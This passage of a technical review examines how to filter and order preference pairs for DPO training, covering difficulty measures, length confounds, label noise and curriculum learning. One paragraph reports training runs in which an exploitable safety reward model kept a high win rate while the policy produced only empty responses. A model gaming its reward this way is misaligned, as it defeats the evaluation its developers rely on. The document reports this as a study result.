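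The method first does six training runs on half the data, which amount to three full passes. The final run, also on half the data, adds another half pass, so the method takes 3.5 times as much training as one pass of ordinary DPO. Scoring every pair three times and trying different fractions of the data to keep take additional compute.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the compute for the difficulty scores much lower, at 20 minutes on eight H100 processors. But it also reports that a full pass over the same data takes 40 minutes, so 20 minutes would cover only one of the six half-data runs. The 20-minute figure probably includes the scoring but not the training of the scoring models. At 20 minutes each, the six runs would take two hours, or 16 processor-hours. That is manageable for an 8B model, but a developer has to repeat the runs for each new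 target model.

Scoring the pairs with a smaller model would take less compute. When Gao and colleagues used a 3B model to rank pairs for a 7B model, the 7B model still benefited, but somewhat less than from its own ranking.

### The results, and longer answers

The table compares ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback with Selective DPO on the easiest half. Both starting models had been through SFT only.

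| Benchmark | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |

These are large gains for a method that only deletes data. Selective DPO also beat methods that change the loss function. The best of those, a weighted form of DPO called WPO, reached raw win rates of 23.7% and 22.2%. Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO figures from an earlier paper, so the comparison is less exact. But they also ran DPO themselves with a tuned learning rate, and training only on easy pairs beat this version for all four models, on both UltraFeedback and a curated set of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla.

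Part of the improvement comes from longer answers, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Correcting for length reduces the gain from 16.4 points to 12.0 for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama. One possible cause is that the chosen response is longer in most pairs. The scoring models would then learn to favour length, and the filter would remove pairs in which the shorter response is better. But the length difference between the two responses hardly varied with difficulty, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

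Pang and colleagues reran the method as a baseline for their own, with GPT-4.1 as the judge on AlpacaEval 2, and found a much bigger length effect.

| Starting model and data | Raw win rate, DPO | Raw win rate, Selective DPO | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 16.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
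| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 3.6% | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 12.2% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.3% | 1.1% | 19.5% | 3.3% |

For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, the raw win rate nearly doubled but the length-controlled rate did not improve. Some of the other figures are doubtful. A win rate of 1.1% looks like a failed run, and Pang and colleagues give Mistral's raw win rate as 5.5% in one place and 3.7% in another. They also had an interest in outperforming the method. Even so, a developer should not count on the original gains without checking the length of the answers.

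### Whether hard pairs exceed the model's capacity

Gao and colleagues believe hard pairs do damage because they require abilities the model lacks. Their main evidence comes from training Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, ordered from easy to hard. They measured each model's win rate during training and fitted a parabola to the results. The win rate peaked after the easiest 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. Pairs that were easy for a small model were mostly easy for a larger one too.

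The percentages are rough, because a parabola is almost flat near its peak, but they come from ten runs per model size and rise steadily with size. The reason for the rise is less clear. A larger model may be able to learn from more of the hard pairs, or bad pairs may just harm it less.

The pairs suggest that both kinds are present. Gao and colleagues looked at pairs near the 60% mark, where Mistral-7B's performance on the Argilla data began to fall. In one, the task is to add 62,944,725 and a 15-digit number, and in another it is to translate Japanese into Filipino. The labels on these pairs are correct, and the tasks are plausibly too hard for a 7B model of that generation.

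Gao and colleagues describe the hardest examples as likely to be mislabelled, to come from a different distribution or to involve complex concepts. In one of the hardest pairs, the prompt asks the model to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response does exactly that, while the chosen one adds a long, unrequested description of the coastline. In another, the chosen response answers a multiple-choice question in the voice of an excited child, and the rejected response is "Yes." In the easiest pairs, the rejected response is the one in a childish voice.

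Validation loss doesn't show whether a pair is too hard for the model or mislabeled, and a mislabeled pair wouldn't become useful to a model with more capacity. If a pair is too hard for the scoring model, what the model learned from other pairs shouldn't help much, and the loss should stay near 0.693. A loss well above that suggests that the pair contradicts what most of the data teaches, or that the scoring model has learned a misleading shortcut.

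Gao and colleagues tested three other explanations, using Mistral-7B and the Argilla data:

- **Wrong labels.** They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still fell when training reached them.
- **Distribution shift.** Hard pairs might differ so much from easy ones that the model forgets what it learned earlier. They mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch to prevent this, but it didn't help.
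- **Learning rate.** Raising or lowering it neither reduced the drop nor delayed it.

The first check is weaker than it seems, because reversing all the hard labels could only have helped if most of them were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. A better version reversed only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, and raised the raw win rate from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama. These small gains make it less likely that wrong labels explain most of the damage, provided the reward model can identify wrong labels.

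The second check makes forgetting an unlikely cause, but the hard pairs could still be teaching something unwanted. The third check addresses the concern from machine teaching that a pair may be too hard at one learning rate and ideal at another, but it covers only one model and one dataset. None of the three checks shows that the model cannot learn from hard pairs. A more direct test would be to have people correct the labels of the hard pairs, then train the model on those pairs and see whether it improves on new prompts that need the same skills.

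*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how useful each pair is by calculating its influence, which is how well its gradient agrees with the gradient on a validation set. In two small models, training on the lowest-influence third of pairs pushed the average margin on held-out pairs below zero, so the models learned the opposite of the preferences in the validation data. Training on the highest-influence pairs led to overfitting, and the middle third worked best.

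For larger models, they replaced influence with two scores that take less compute and kept pairs in the middle range of both. Preparing the scores takes about one pass of training, compared with three for Selective DPO. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the selected 64% of the data had a win rate of 84.0% against its own starting point on UltraFeedback test prompts. The win rate was 77.6% when it was trained on all the data. Training on only the dropped pairs gave 64.3%, so those pairs still improved the model on their own, even though adding them to the selected ones made the result worse. The selections overlapped less between model families than within one, so pairs worth dropping for one model may be worth keeping for another.

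### When the hard pairs are the rare ones

A filter based on validation loss is likely to remove pairs of a kind that is rare in the dataset. The scoring models learn mostly from common kinds of pair, so an unusual pair can have a high loss even if its label is right and the model could learn it from a few more examples like it.

Suppose 300 of 60,000 pairs teach the model to refuse a type of dangerous request that looks harmless. Nearly all the other pairs reward helpful answers, so all 300 could end up in the discarded half. Losing them would barely affect the model's score on the usual benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. If such requests were as common there as in the training data, only about four would appear.

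On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4 after ordinary DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO, which removes hard pairs. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the format of the answers, which were often correct but too conversational for the automatic marking, and partly to the removal of hard pairs, many of which involve mathematics. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6. The other three models also scored lower after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

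The evidence on safety is less direct. *SAFER* (2025) removed 2% to 10% of the pairs used to train reward models, choosing those that looked mislabelled or low-quality. For a 1B model, the safety score was highest with 4% removed and slightly lower beyond that. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of "informative yet rare boundary cases", but the drop was small and the filter did not select for difficulty.

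With some measures of difficulty, a filter would directly target the pairs that safety training needs most. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, have the untrained model answer each prompt and compare its answer with the safe and the unsafe response:

$$m = \cos(\text{own answer, safe response}) - \cos(\text{own answer, unsafe response}).$$

The cosines measure similarity of meaning, and a pair with a low $m$ is hard. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.3 to the safe response and 0.8 to the unsafe one, $m$ is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. These hard pairs come from prompts on which the model already misbehaves, so deleting them would leave mainly prompts it handles well.

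Kumar and colleagues kept the hard pairs and introduced them later in training, updating the reference model between stages. Averaged over three models, the rate of harmful responses to new kinds of prompt was 13.6 percentage points lower than after ordinary DPO. They did not test a method that deletes the hard pairs, so the experiment shows that a model can train on them safely but not how much they contributed.

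Developers should check the labels of hard safety pairs before protecting those pairs from removal. Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, were unsafe, because the label only marks the safer of the two responses. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where "rejected" often means less helpful, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. Some of the pairs that a filter would remove from such data should be removed.

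If the labels are sound, the simplest protection is to filter each category separately. *DRoP* (2024), a study of image classifiers, criticizes the practice of judging methods for removing training data only on average performance. It sets a quota for each class, which gave the best balance between average and worst-class accuracy. A developer could likewise set a minimum number of pairs for each type of dangerous request and test the model on each type.

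Another option is to set the hard pairs aside and rescore them later. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025) tracked the losses of 16 pairs over 30,000 training steps and found that their relative difficulty shifted as the model changed. Its method selects pairs afresh from every batch. A simpler version is possible after Selective DPO. The target model has not trained on the discarded pairs, so its own loss on them is already a validation loss, and no new scoring models are needed. Pairs whose loss has dropped below 0.693 could go into a second round. Rescoring won't recover a rare pair if the first round taught the model nothing related to it.

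A developer can also rewrite a hard pair. In the ferry example, they would only need to remove the unwanted description from the chosen response, and they could split a long calculation into several shorter ones. Pang and colleagues change the training method instead. They define hard pairs as those with the smallest gaps between judge scores. They run DPO on most of UltraFeedback, then SFT on the chosen responses of the 7,387 hardest pairs. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. When they treated 18,653 pairs as hard, the length-controlled rate was only 6.5%. This approach depends on the chosen responses being good, because SFT would also teach the model to imitate a mislabelled response.

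Finally, a developer can keep the pair for a larger model. In the Qwen experiment, the 14B model could use roughly 1,200 more of Argilla's 7,000 pairs (about 17%) than the 3B model could. This doesn't help the people who use the smaller model, though. If the pair teaches a refusal that the smaller model needs before release, the developer still has to find an easier way to teach it.

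## Why studies disagree about easy and hard pairs

Several studies support the advice from Gao and colleagues to drop the hardest pairs, but at least one group trained only on the hardest pairs and also reported gains. Part of the conflict arises because the studies define "hard" differently. The word can describe the two responses, a model's ranking of them, or the prompt.

### Three measures with one name

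The *judge gap* is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The judge can be a person, a language model or a reward model. A small gap means the judge scored the two responses almost equally.

The *implicit margin* is the implicit reward margin from DPO. A small or negative margin means the model has not learned to rank the pair as labelled. The margin is zero for every pair when training starts, so a developer has to compute it with a model that has already had some preference training.

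The *prompt score* is the average reward of the target model's own answers to a prompt. A low score means the model answers the prompt badly, regardless of the responses in the dataset.

The table gives invented figures for four pairs. The margins use $\beta=0.1$ and come from a model trained on other pairs.

| Pair | Judge scores (chosen, rejected) | Judge gap | Change in log-probability (chosen, rejected) | Implicit margin |
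|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear or vague explanation | 9, 4 | 5 | +12, −8 | 2.0 |
| B: right or wrong answer to a long sum | 9, 3 | 6 | −3, −1 | −0.2 |
| C: two good recipes, one with a tidier list | 8.5, 8 | 0.5 | +9, −6 | 1.5 |
| D: short answer or padded answer | 7, 5 | 2 | −5, +10 | −1.5 |

Ranked from hardest to easiest, the pairs are C, D, A, B by judge gap and D, B, C, A by implicit margin. The correlation between these rankings is zero. The judge easily detects the wrong total in B, but the model being trained cannot. In C, the judge gives the two responses nearly equal scores, while the model has learned to favour tidy lists. A developer who keeps the easiest half would train on A and B if using judge gap, and on A and C if using implicit margin. The prompt score would probably mark B as hard, since a model that cannot identify the right total will seldom produce it.

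Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found that judge gaps and implicit margins often contradict each other on the same data. They propose selecting pairs by "alignment potential", which is how far the model's current implicit margin falls below the gap it should reach. Subtracting the margin from that gap gives 6.2 for B, 3.5 for D, 3.0 for A and −1.0 for C (a real version would first have to put both on the same scale). This measure resembles the surrogate teacher from machine teaching, which looks for examples that the learner gets wrong and a good model would get right. Huang, Wu and colleagues report that their measure selected better training data than existing ones for several models and training objectives.

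### Opposite ends of the same ranking

The sharpest disagreement is over the pairs with the smallest implicit margins. Qi, Xu and Jin, in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the lowest 10%, while Selective DPO discards pairs at that end of the ranking. Different measures cannot explain this, because the validation loss in Selective DPO rises as the implicit margin falls, so both methods would put the pairs in the same order if they used the same scoring model.

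The margins came from a Llama-3 model that had already been through several rounds of DPO, and the selected pairs were then used to train the 8B Tulu 3 SFT model. The table shows length-controlled win rates. People labelled the SHP pairs, and the other three datasets have automatic labels.

| Dataset | 10% with smallest margins | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
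| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

A selected tenth of the data matched the full set, but a random tenth nearly matched it too, and selection added about one point. With 805 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 18% is about 1.4 points, so none of the four gains is convincing on its own, although all four are in the same direction.

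The theoretical case for choosing pairs with small margins is that they have the most weight in the DPO gradient. However, the weight keeps rising as the margin falls below zero, and Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable because they reverse the labelled preference. Their method still sorts by signed value, so it takes the most negative pairs first. From the invented set, it would take D, which has a weight of 0.82. The argument also leaves out the rest of the gradient, which differs between pairs as well.

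Their second argument is that a pair is most informative when the model is most uncertain about it. That is reasonable if the label is reliable, but a pair can also be uncertain because judges have no clear preference between the two responses.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs. On the Skywork data, accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 69% with all pairs to 78% with the selected tenth, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 84% to 61%. A model trained on a random tenth scored 63% on reasoning, so the drop came mostly from having less data.

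One study reports that Selective DPO did worse than the study's own method, and worse than random selection on UltraFeedback. But it describes Selective DPO as using the reward model's uncertainty, which the original method does not do, and its test kept 10% of the pairs instead of 50%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

### The case for a clear difference

Wibisono and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of difficulty by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. They defined easy pairs as those with a large gap between the two answers' rewards, and tested them in reward model training, in DPO and in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to one prompt. Easy pairs consistently gave better results than hard ones, even when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates, and the advantage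 was largest for small models. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute.

Two other studies found that large gaps help and linked the benefit to noise. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated how far the loss on a finite sample differs from its expected value under the Bradley-Terry model. This error was smaller for data with larger and more consistent reward differences. Reward models trained on such data were also more accurate in experiments with three open models, and the conclusion extended to DPO.

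Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels for close pairs are unreliable. A judge picks the worse response 45% of the time when the true rewards differ by 0.2, but only 2% of the time when they differ by 4.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, identify "parameter shrinkage" as the harm from noisy data. If judges prefer the chosen response in 95% of pairs of some kind, for example, the fitted margin is 2.9. If mistakes reverse a fifth of the labels, the share drops to 77% and the fitted margin to 1.2, so the model learns the preference much more weakly. To counter this, *Less is More* combines judge gaps with implicit margins and keeps pairs where the combined margin is large.

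### Imitating the better of two close responses

In UltraFeedback, the judge scores differ by less than one point in about half of the pairs, so dropping close pairs can remove a lot of data. Pang and colleagues divided the dataset into three bands by the size of the score gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Both the raw and the length-controlled win rates fell as the gap narrowed. The model also learned the close pairs more slowly.

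Their method of following DPO with SFT on the closest pairs, called MixDPO, has this objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-h)\log\sigma(z) \;-\; \frac{h}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t}).$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the judge gap is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, $z$ is the implicit margin, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response. Close pairs therefore get only the SFT term, which ignores the rejected response. Dividing by $T$ keeps long responses from dominating the loss.

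Two responses with close scores often have much in common, and that is when DPO is most likely to lower the probability of both. Imitation avoids this because it does not train the model against any particular response. It also makes a wrong label less harmful. If the responses score 8.5 and 8.4, imitating the wrong one does almost no harm, whereas DPO would push the model away from the better answer. If they score 3.0 and 2.9, however, the model learns to write a bad answer even when the label is right.

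Pang and colleagues trained a model with DPO on clear pairs, then compared stopping there, continuing with DPO on the close pairs, and running SFT on the chosen responses of the close pairs. SFT gave the best length-controlled win rate, with little loss in raw win rate. This shows that the objective matters, but not that close pairs contain anything special, because SFT on the chosen responses of clear pairs might have worked just as well.

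MixDPO's gain over DPO does not seem to depend much on which judge defines the gap. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MixDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.5% with GPT-4o-mini scores and 29.0% with reward model scores, compared with 19.5% for DPO.

### Which of the model's own answers to reject

When the target model writes both responses, a developer can sample many answers and choose how large the gap between the two scores should be. Developers usually sample five answers and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt to test whether other pairings work better.

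For each prompt, the researchers took the best answer, the worst answer, and the answers with scores closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. These seven answers form 21 kinds of pair, and the researchers trained four models on each kind with DPO, for 84 runs in total. The table shows length-controlled win rates when the chosen answer was at $\mu+2\sigma$.

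| Rejected answer | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 14.8% | 42.6% | 15.3% | 30.9% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.5% | 48.2% | 18.1% | 32.6% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 18.9% | 47.7% | 17.5% | 30.5% |
| $\mu$ | 18.6% | 47.8% | 16.7% | 26.8% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 15.9% | 34.6% | 11.2% | 21.9% |

Very close pairs did badly, as in most of the studies above, but so did the pairs with the widest gap. Pairing the best answer with the worst gave the lowest training loss but a worse model, which Xiao, Ye and colleagues interpret as overfitting. The model hardly ever writes an answer as bad as the worst of 200, so learning to avoid it corrects few real mistakes.

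The gap is also only part of the explanation. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three kinds of pair with the same gap of two standard deviations gave different results. Choosing $\mu$ over $\mu-2\sigma$ gave 38.8%, choosing $\mu+\sigma$ over $\mu-\sigma$ gave 43.7%, and choosing $\mu+2\sigma$ over $\mu$ gave 47.8%. When a study compares large gaps with small ones, some of the apparent benefit of a larger gap may therefore come from the chosen responses being better.

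The practical rule from Xiao, Ye and colleagues is to choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of five random ones. They use the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. If scores follow a normal distribution, it lies on average only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, but the table suggests this makes little difference.

Sampling more answers per prompt brings modest gains. With five samples per prompt, the usual pairing of best and worst answers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 45.2%. With 400 samples, that pairing fell to 42.0%, while pairing the best answer with one two standard deviations below the mean ($\mu-2\sigma$) reached 49.1%. Gaining about four points over the five-sample result therefore took 80 times as many samples.

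### Prompts the model answers badly

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, studied the difficulty of prompts rather than pairs in self-play training, where a model learns from comparisons between its own answers. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they scored ten answers from the target model and called the prompt hard if the average reward was low. They then ran DPO on the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, using either the hardest quarter of prompts or an equal number of the others.

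| Target model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Same number of other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts raised the length-controlled win rates of all three models, but they helped the two weaker models less than other prompts did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest of the three, gained about as much from hard prompts as from the others.

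Training only on the easiest 30% of prompts raised the Tulu model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for all prompts and 33.5% for a random 30%. The 38.9% is probably somewhat inflated, because 30% was the fraction that scored highest for this model on the same test. On Arena-Hard, the gain over training on all prompts was 1.3 points for the Tulu model and 1.9 for Mistral.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the models' limited capacity, because improving the chosen responses did not solve it. Taking the best of 20 answers to the hard prompts did not help. Using answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the chosen responses left the length-controlled win rate at 34.4% in one setting and cut it to 26.1% in another. The Llama-3-70B-Instruct result is weak evidence about capacity, because pairing a stronger model's answers with the target model's own may allow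 the same shortcut as in the safety experiments by Wang and colleagues.

The prompt score also has a weakness. Reward models learn only from comparisons within a prompt, so their average scores may not be comparable across prompts. To check the score, Xiao, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of 800 prompts. They sorted the prompt scores and GPT-4o's ratings into four levels each, and the levels agreed in more than 85% of cases. The score therefore seems to capture much of what another model would consider difficult.

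### Careful selection against chance

A selection method has to beat a random sample of the same size by enough to justify the extra work. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in online DPO, where the current model writes new responses throughout training. It compared random selection with an active method that used the same number of labels. The active method first picks the prompts where the model is least certain what to write, then picks from those the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

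Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate. In a harmlessness task judged by GPT-5-mini, random selection led to a higher win rate against the model's own starting point than active selection did for Llama-3.2-3B (85.5% vs. 78.5%), Qwen3-1.7B (85.1% vs. 66.4%) and Gemma-2B (68.5% vs. 65.1%). Active selection did slightly better on general benchmarks, but each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection.

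Active selection was more useful when the judge was easy to exploit. With the safety reward model Beaver-7B, Gemma-2B's scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection, because some runs collapsed, but did not fall under active selection. In one collapsed run, every sampled response was empty by step 500, while the win rate stayed above 70%. Using a better judge seems an easier remedy, since no runs collapsed under either selection method with the stronger Skywork reward model. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and no model above 7B, so other selection rules may do better.

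Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, were more successful with a method that chooses pairs before anyone has labelled them. The developer generates many responses per prompt and pays for labels only on the most informative pairs. For each pair, let $g$ be the gradient of the implicit margin with respect to the model's parameters. Averaging $gg^\top$ over the selected pairs gives a matrix $\Sigma$, which shows how much the data reveals about each direction in parameter space. A second matrix, $I$, shows how strongly each direction affects what the model writes. With $n$ labels, the trained model falls short of the ideal one by an amount on the order of

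$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big).$$

Han and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form for softmax models under several assumptions, including that the model class contains the ideal policy. The best selection minimizes the trace.

A small example shows when this helps. Suppose a model has two independent parameters, one for accuracy and one for length, with weights of 4 and 1 in $I$. Each pair differs in only one of the two, and a share $p$ of the selected pairs differ in accuracy. The trace is then $4/p + 1/(1-p)$, which reaches its minimum of 9 at $p=2/3$. If half the pairs in the pool differ in accuracy, random selection gives a trace of 10 and needs 11% more labels than the best selection to reach the same trace. If only a tenth do, random selection gives a trace of about 41 and needs about 4.6 times as many labels as the best selection.

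Random selection therefore works nearly as well as the best selection when the pool already contains a sensible mix of differences between responses, but it works poorly when the important differences are rare. Fresh samples from a capable model may often contain such a mix, which would help explain the results in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. A pair's effect on the model also depends on what the model can learn from it, which a single scale from easy to hard can't capture.

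In simulations with a linear model, Han and colleagues' method reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with Dope, another method based on experimental design. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on half of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset. The model had a higher win rate when trained on the half their method selected than on an arbitrary half. These are small, old models, so the advantage may not carry over to current ones.

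### What explains each disagreement

Studies measure difficulty in different ways, so their advice about "hard" data can conflict even when all the results are right. Dropping hard prompts, dropping close pairs and dropping pairs with low implicit margins remove different data. But this does not explain why Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues report gains from opposite ends of nearly the same ranking. The scoring models may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues used copies of the target model trained on the same dataset, while Qi and colleagues used a finished model with different training. The two studies also kept different fractions of their data. A direct test would be to train on each end of one ranking, with equal numbers of pairs and a random sample for comparison.

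Differences between the models being trained explain part of the variation in how much hard data hurts. Easy pairs helped small models most in the study by Wibisono and colleagues, and the disadvantage of hard prompts almost vanished for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But Qi and colleagues favoured hard pairs for the same Tulu 3 starting model that learned poorly from hard prompts. They measured a length-controlled win rate of 2.6% for that model before training, whereas Xiao, Kim and colleagues measured 18.1%, so even results for the same model and benchmark are not directly comparable.

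The training method matters most for close pairs, which lowered performance under DPO and raised it when Pang and colleagues used them for SFT.

Label noise makes hard pairs look worse than they are. Gao and colleagues found that hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than in the cleaner Argilla data. Noise is probably not the whole cause, because easy pairs were still better when Wibisono and colleagues used an oracle. Correcting labels should make some hard pairs usable, but a small model may still learn more from the easy ones.

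## Ordering the examples: curriculum and self-paced learning

A curriculum changes the order in which the target model sees preference pairs, usually by putting the easy ones first, while a filter changes which pairs it trains on. The best teacher in iterative machine teaching often moves from easy examples to hard ones, but it chooses the examples as well as their order. Many experiments with preference data also change both selection and order at once, so isolating the effect of order takes some care.

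### Starting with easy examples

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, trained a small neural network to classify pictures as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. The easy training set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. They varied how many passes the network made over the easy set before switching to the full range of shapes, for up to 256 passes in total. Over 20 random starts, test error was lowest with the longest easy phase they tried, 128 passes.

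The easy set also gave the network extra data, so they trained another network on the two sets mixed together. This network did significantly worse than the one with the full curriculum, so the order itself helped in this experiment. The mixed-data network did only about as well as one that switched sets after 16 passes, and a network trained on the easy shapes alone did poorly.

The gain was smaller for a language model that ranked possible next words in five-word stretches of Wikipedia. The model started with text containing only the 5,000 most common words, and its vocabulary grew by 5,000 words with each pass until it reached 20,000. The log of the correct word's rank averaged 2.78, compared with 2.83 for a model that used the full vocabulary from the start.

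Bengio and colleagues suggest that a curriculum works like a continuation method, which minimizes a smoothed version of the loss and then gradually restores the detail. The loss $\theta^2/10-\cos(2\pi\theta)$, for example, has a dip near every whole number, with the deepest at 0. Gradient descent with small steps from $\theta=5$ gets stuck at about 4.97. Averaging the loss over a window of width 1 removes the cosine and leaves $\theta^2/10$ plus a constant, whose only minimum is at 0, so descent reaches 0. When the cosine is restored, $\theta$ is already in the deepest dip.

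Easy examples may serve the same purpose as the smoothed loss, though this is a hypothesis. It also seems less relevant to preference training, which starts from a model that already writes well rather than from random parameters.

One formal definition of a curriculum gives every example a weight that never falls during training and ends at 1, while the variety of the training examples increases. A curriculum in this sense eventually uses all the data. Selective DPO never trains on the hardest pairs, so it is a filter rather than a curriculum, even when it sorts the remaining pairs.

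### Letting the model set the pace

Bengio and colleagues decided in advance which examples were easy. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, let the current model decide. Their method, self-paced learning, minimizes

$$\min_{w,\;v\in\{0,1\}^n}\; r(w)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\ell_i(w)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i .$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $r(w)$ is a penalty that discourages extreme values, and $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on example $i$. The weight $v_i$ is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it is not. Including an example changes the objective by $\ell_i-\lambda$, so the best choice is to include exactly those examples whose loss is below the threshold $\lambda$. (The paper writes the threshold as $1/K$.)

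Suppose four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6.

| Loss | Change in objective if included, $\lambda=0.6$ | Change in objective if included, $\lambda=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 1.6 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

A threshold of 0.6 admits two examples, and a threshold of 1.0 admits three. The algorithm alternates between choosing examples for the current parameters and training on the chosen examples, and raises the threshold after each round. Kumar, Packer and Koller raised it by a factor of 1.3. Starting from 0.6, the third example would enter after two increases and the fourth after four if the losses stayed the same, but training on the first two examples also changes the model's loss on the others.

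Self-paced learning was designed for models that must guess something the training data leaves out, such as where an animal is in a photograph. A bad early guess can trap such a model. In an experiment on DNA sequences, ordinary training ended with a test error of 50% in 18 of 100 runs, and self-paced training did so in one. The gains on the other three tasks were smaller, and training sometimes took much longer (53 minutes instead of 18 for handwritten digits). Self-paced training eventually uses every example, so these gains cannot come from permanently leaving out the hard ones.

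*Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* (2015) points out that a curriculum fixed in advance ignores feedback from the learner, while self-paced learning cannot use what the teacher already knows and is prone to overfitting. The paper proposes a way to combine the two.

### Why the threshold fails at the start of DPO

The self-paced rule fails at the first step when applied directly to DPO, because every pair starts with the same loss of 0.693. A threshold of 0.6 admits no pairs, so the model does not train and the losses never change. Any threshold above 0.693 admits all of them. The model's own DPO loss contains no information about difficulty until training has made the pairs' losses differ.

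Setting the threshold just above 0.693 doesn't solve the problem. With $\lambda=0.7$, a pair drops out once its margin falls below about −0.014, and after one or two updates a margin that small is mostly noise. The tie also returns whenever the developer resets the reference model to the current target model.

Kumar, Packer and Koller had a related problem because their method needs reasonable starting parameters, so they ran two ordinary iterations on all the examples before selecting any. Similarly, a developer using DPO could train on a random sample of pairs first, then rank the rest. The developer could instead use a separate scoring model, as Selective DPO does to get its validation losses. Judge gaps don't have this problem because they don't depend on the DPO loss.

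Loss is a better measure of a pair's difficulty if the model has not trained on that pair. Training lowers a pair's loss even if the pair was hard, so the pairs a self-paced method admits early will tend to look easy later. In an extreme case, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) found in *When Do Curricula Work?* that an image classifier's training losses no longer agreed with other measures of difficulty after 180 passes, and they suspect that it had memorized the images.

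### What order adds when the data stays the same

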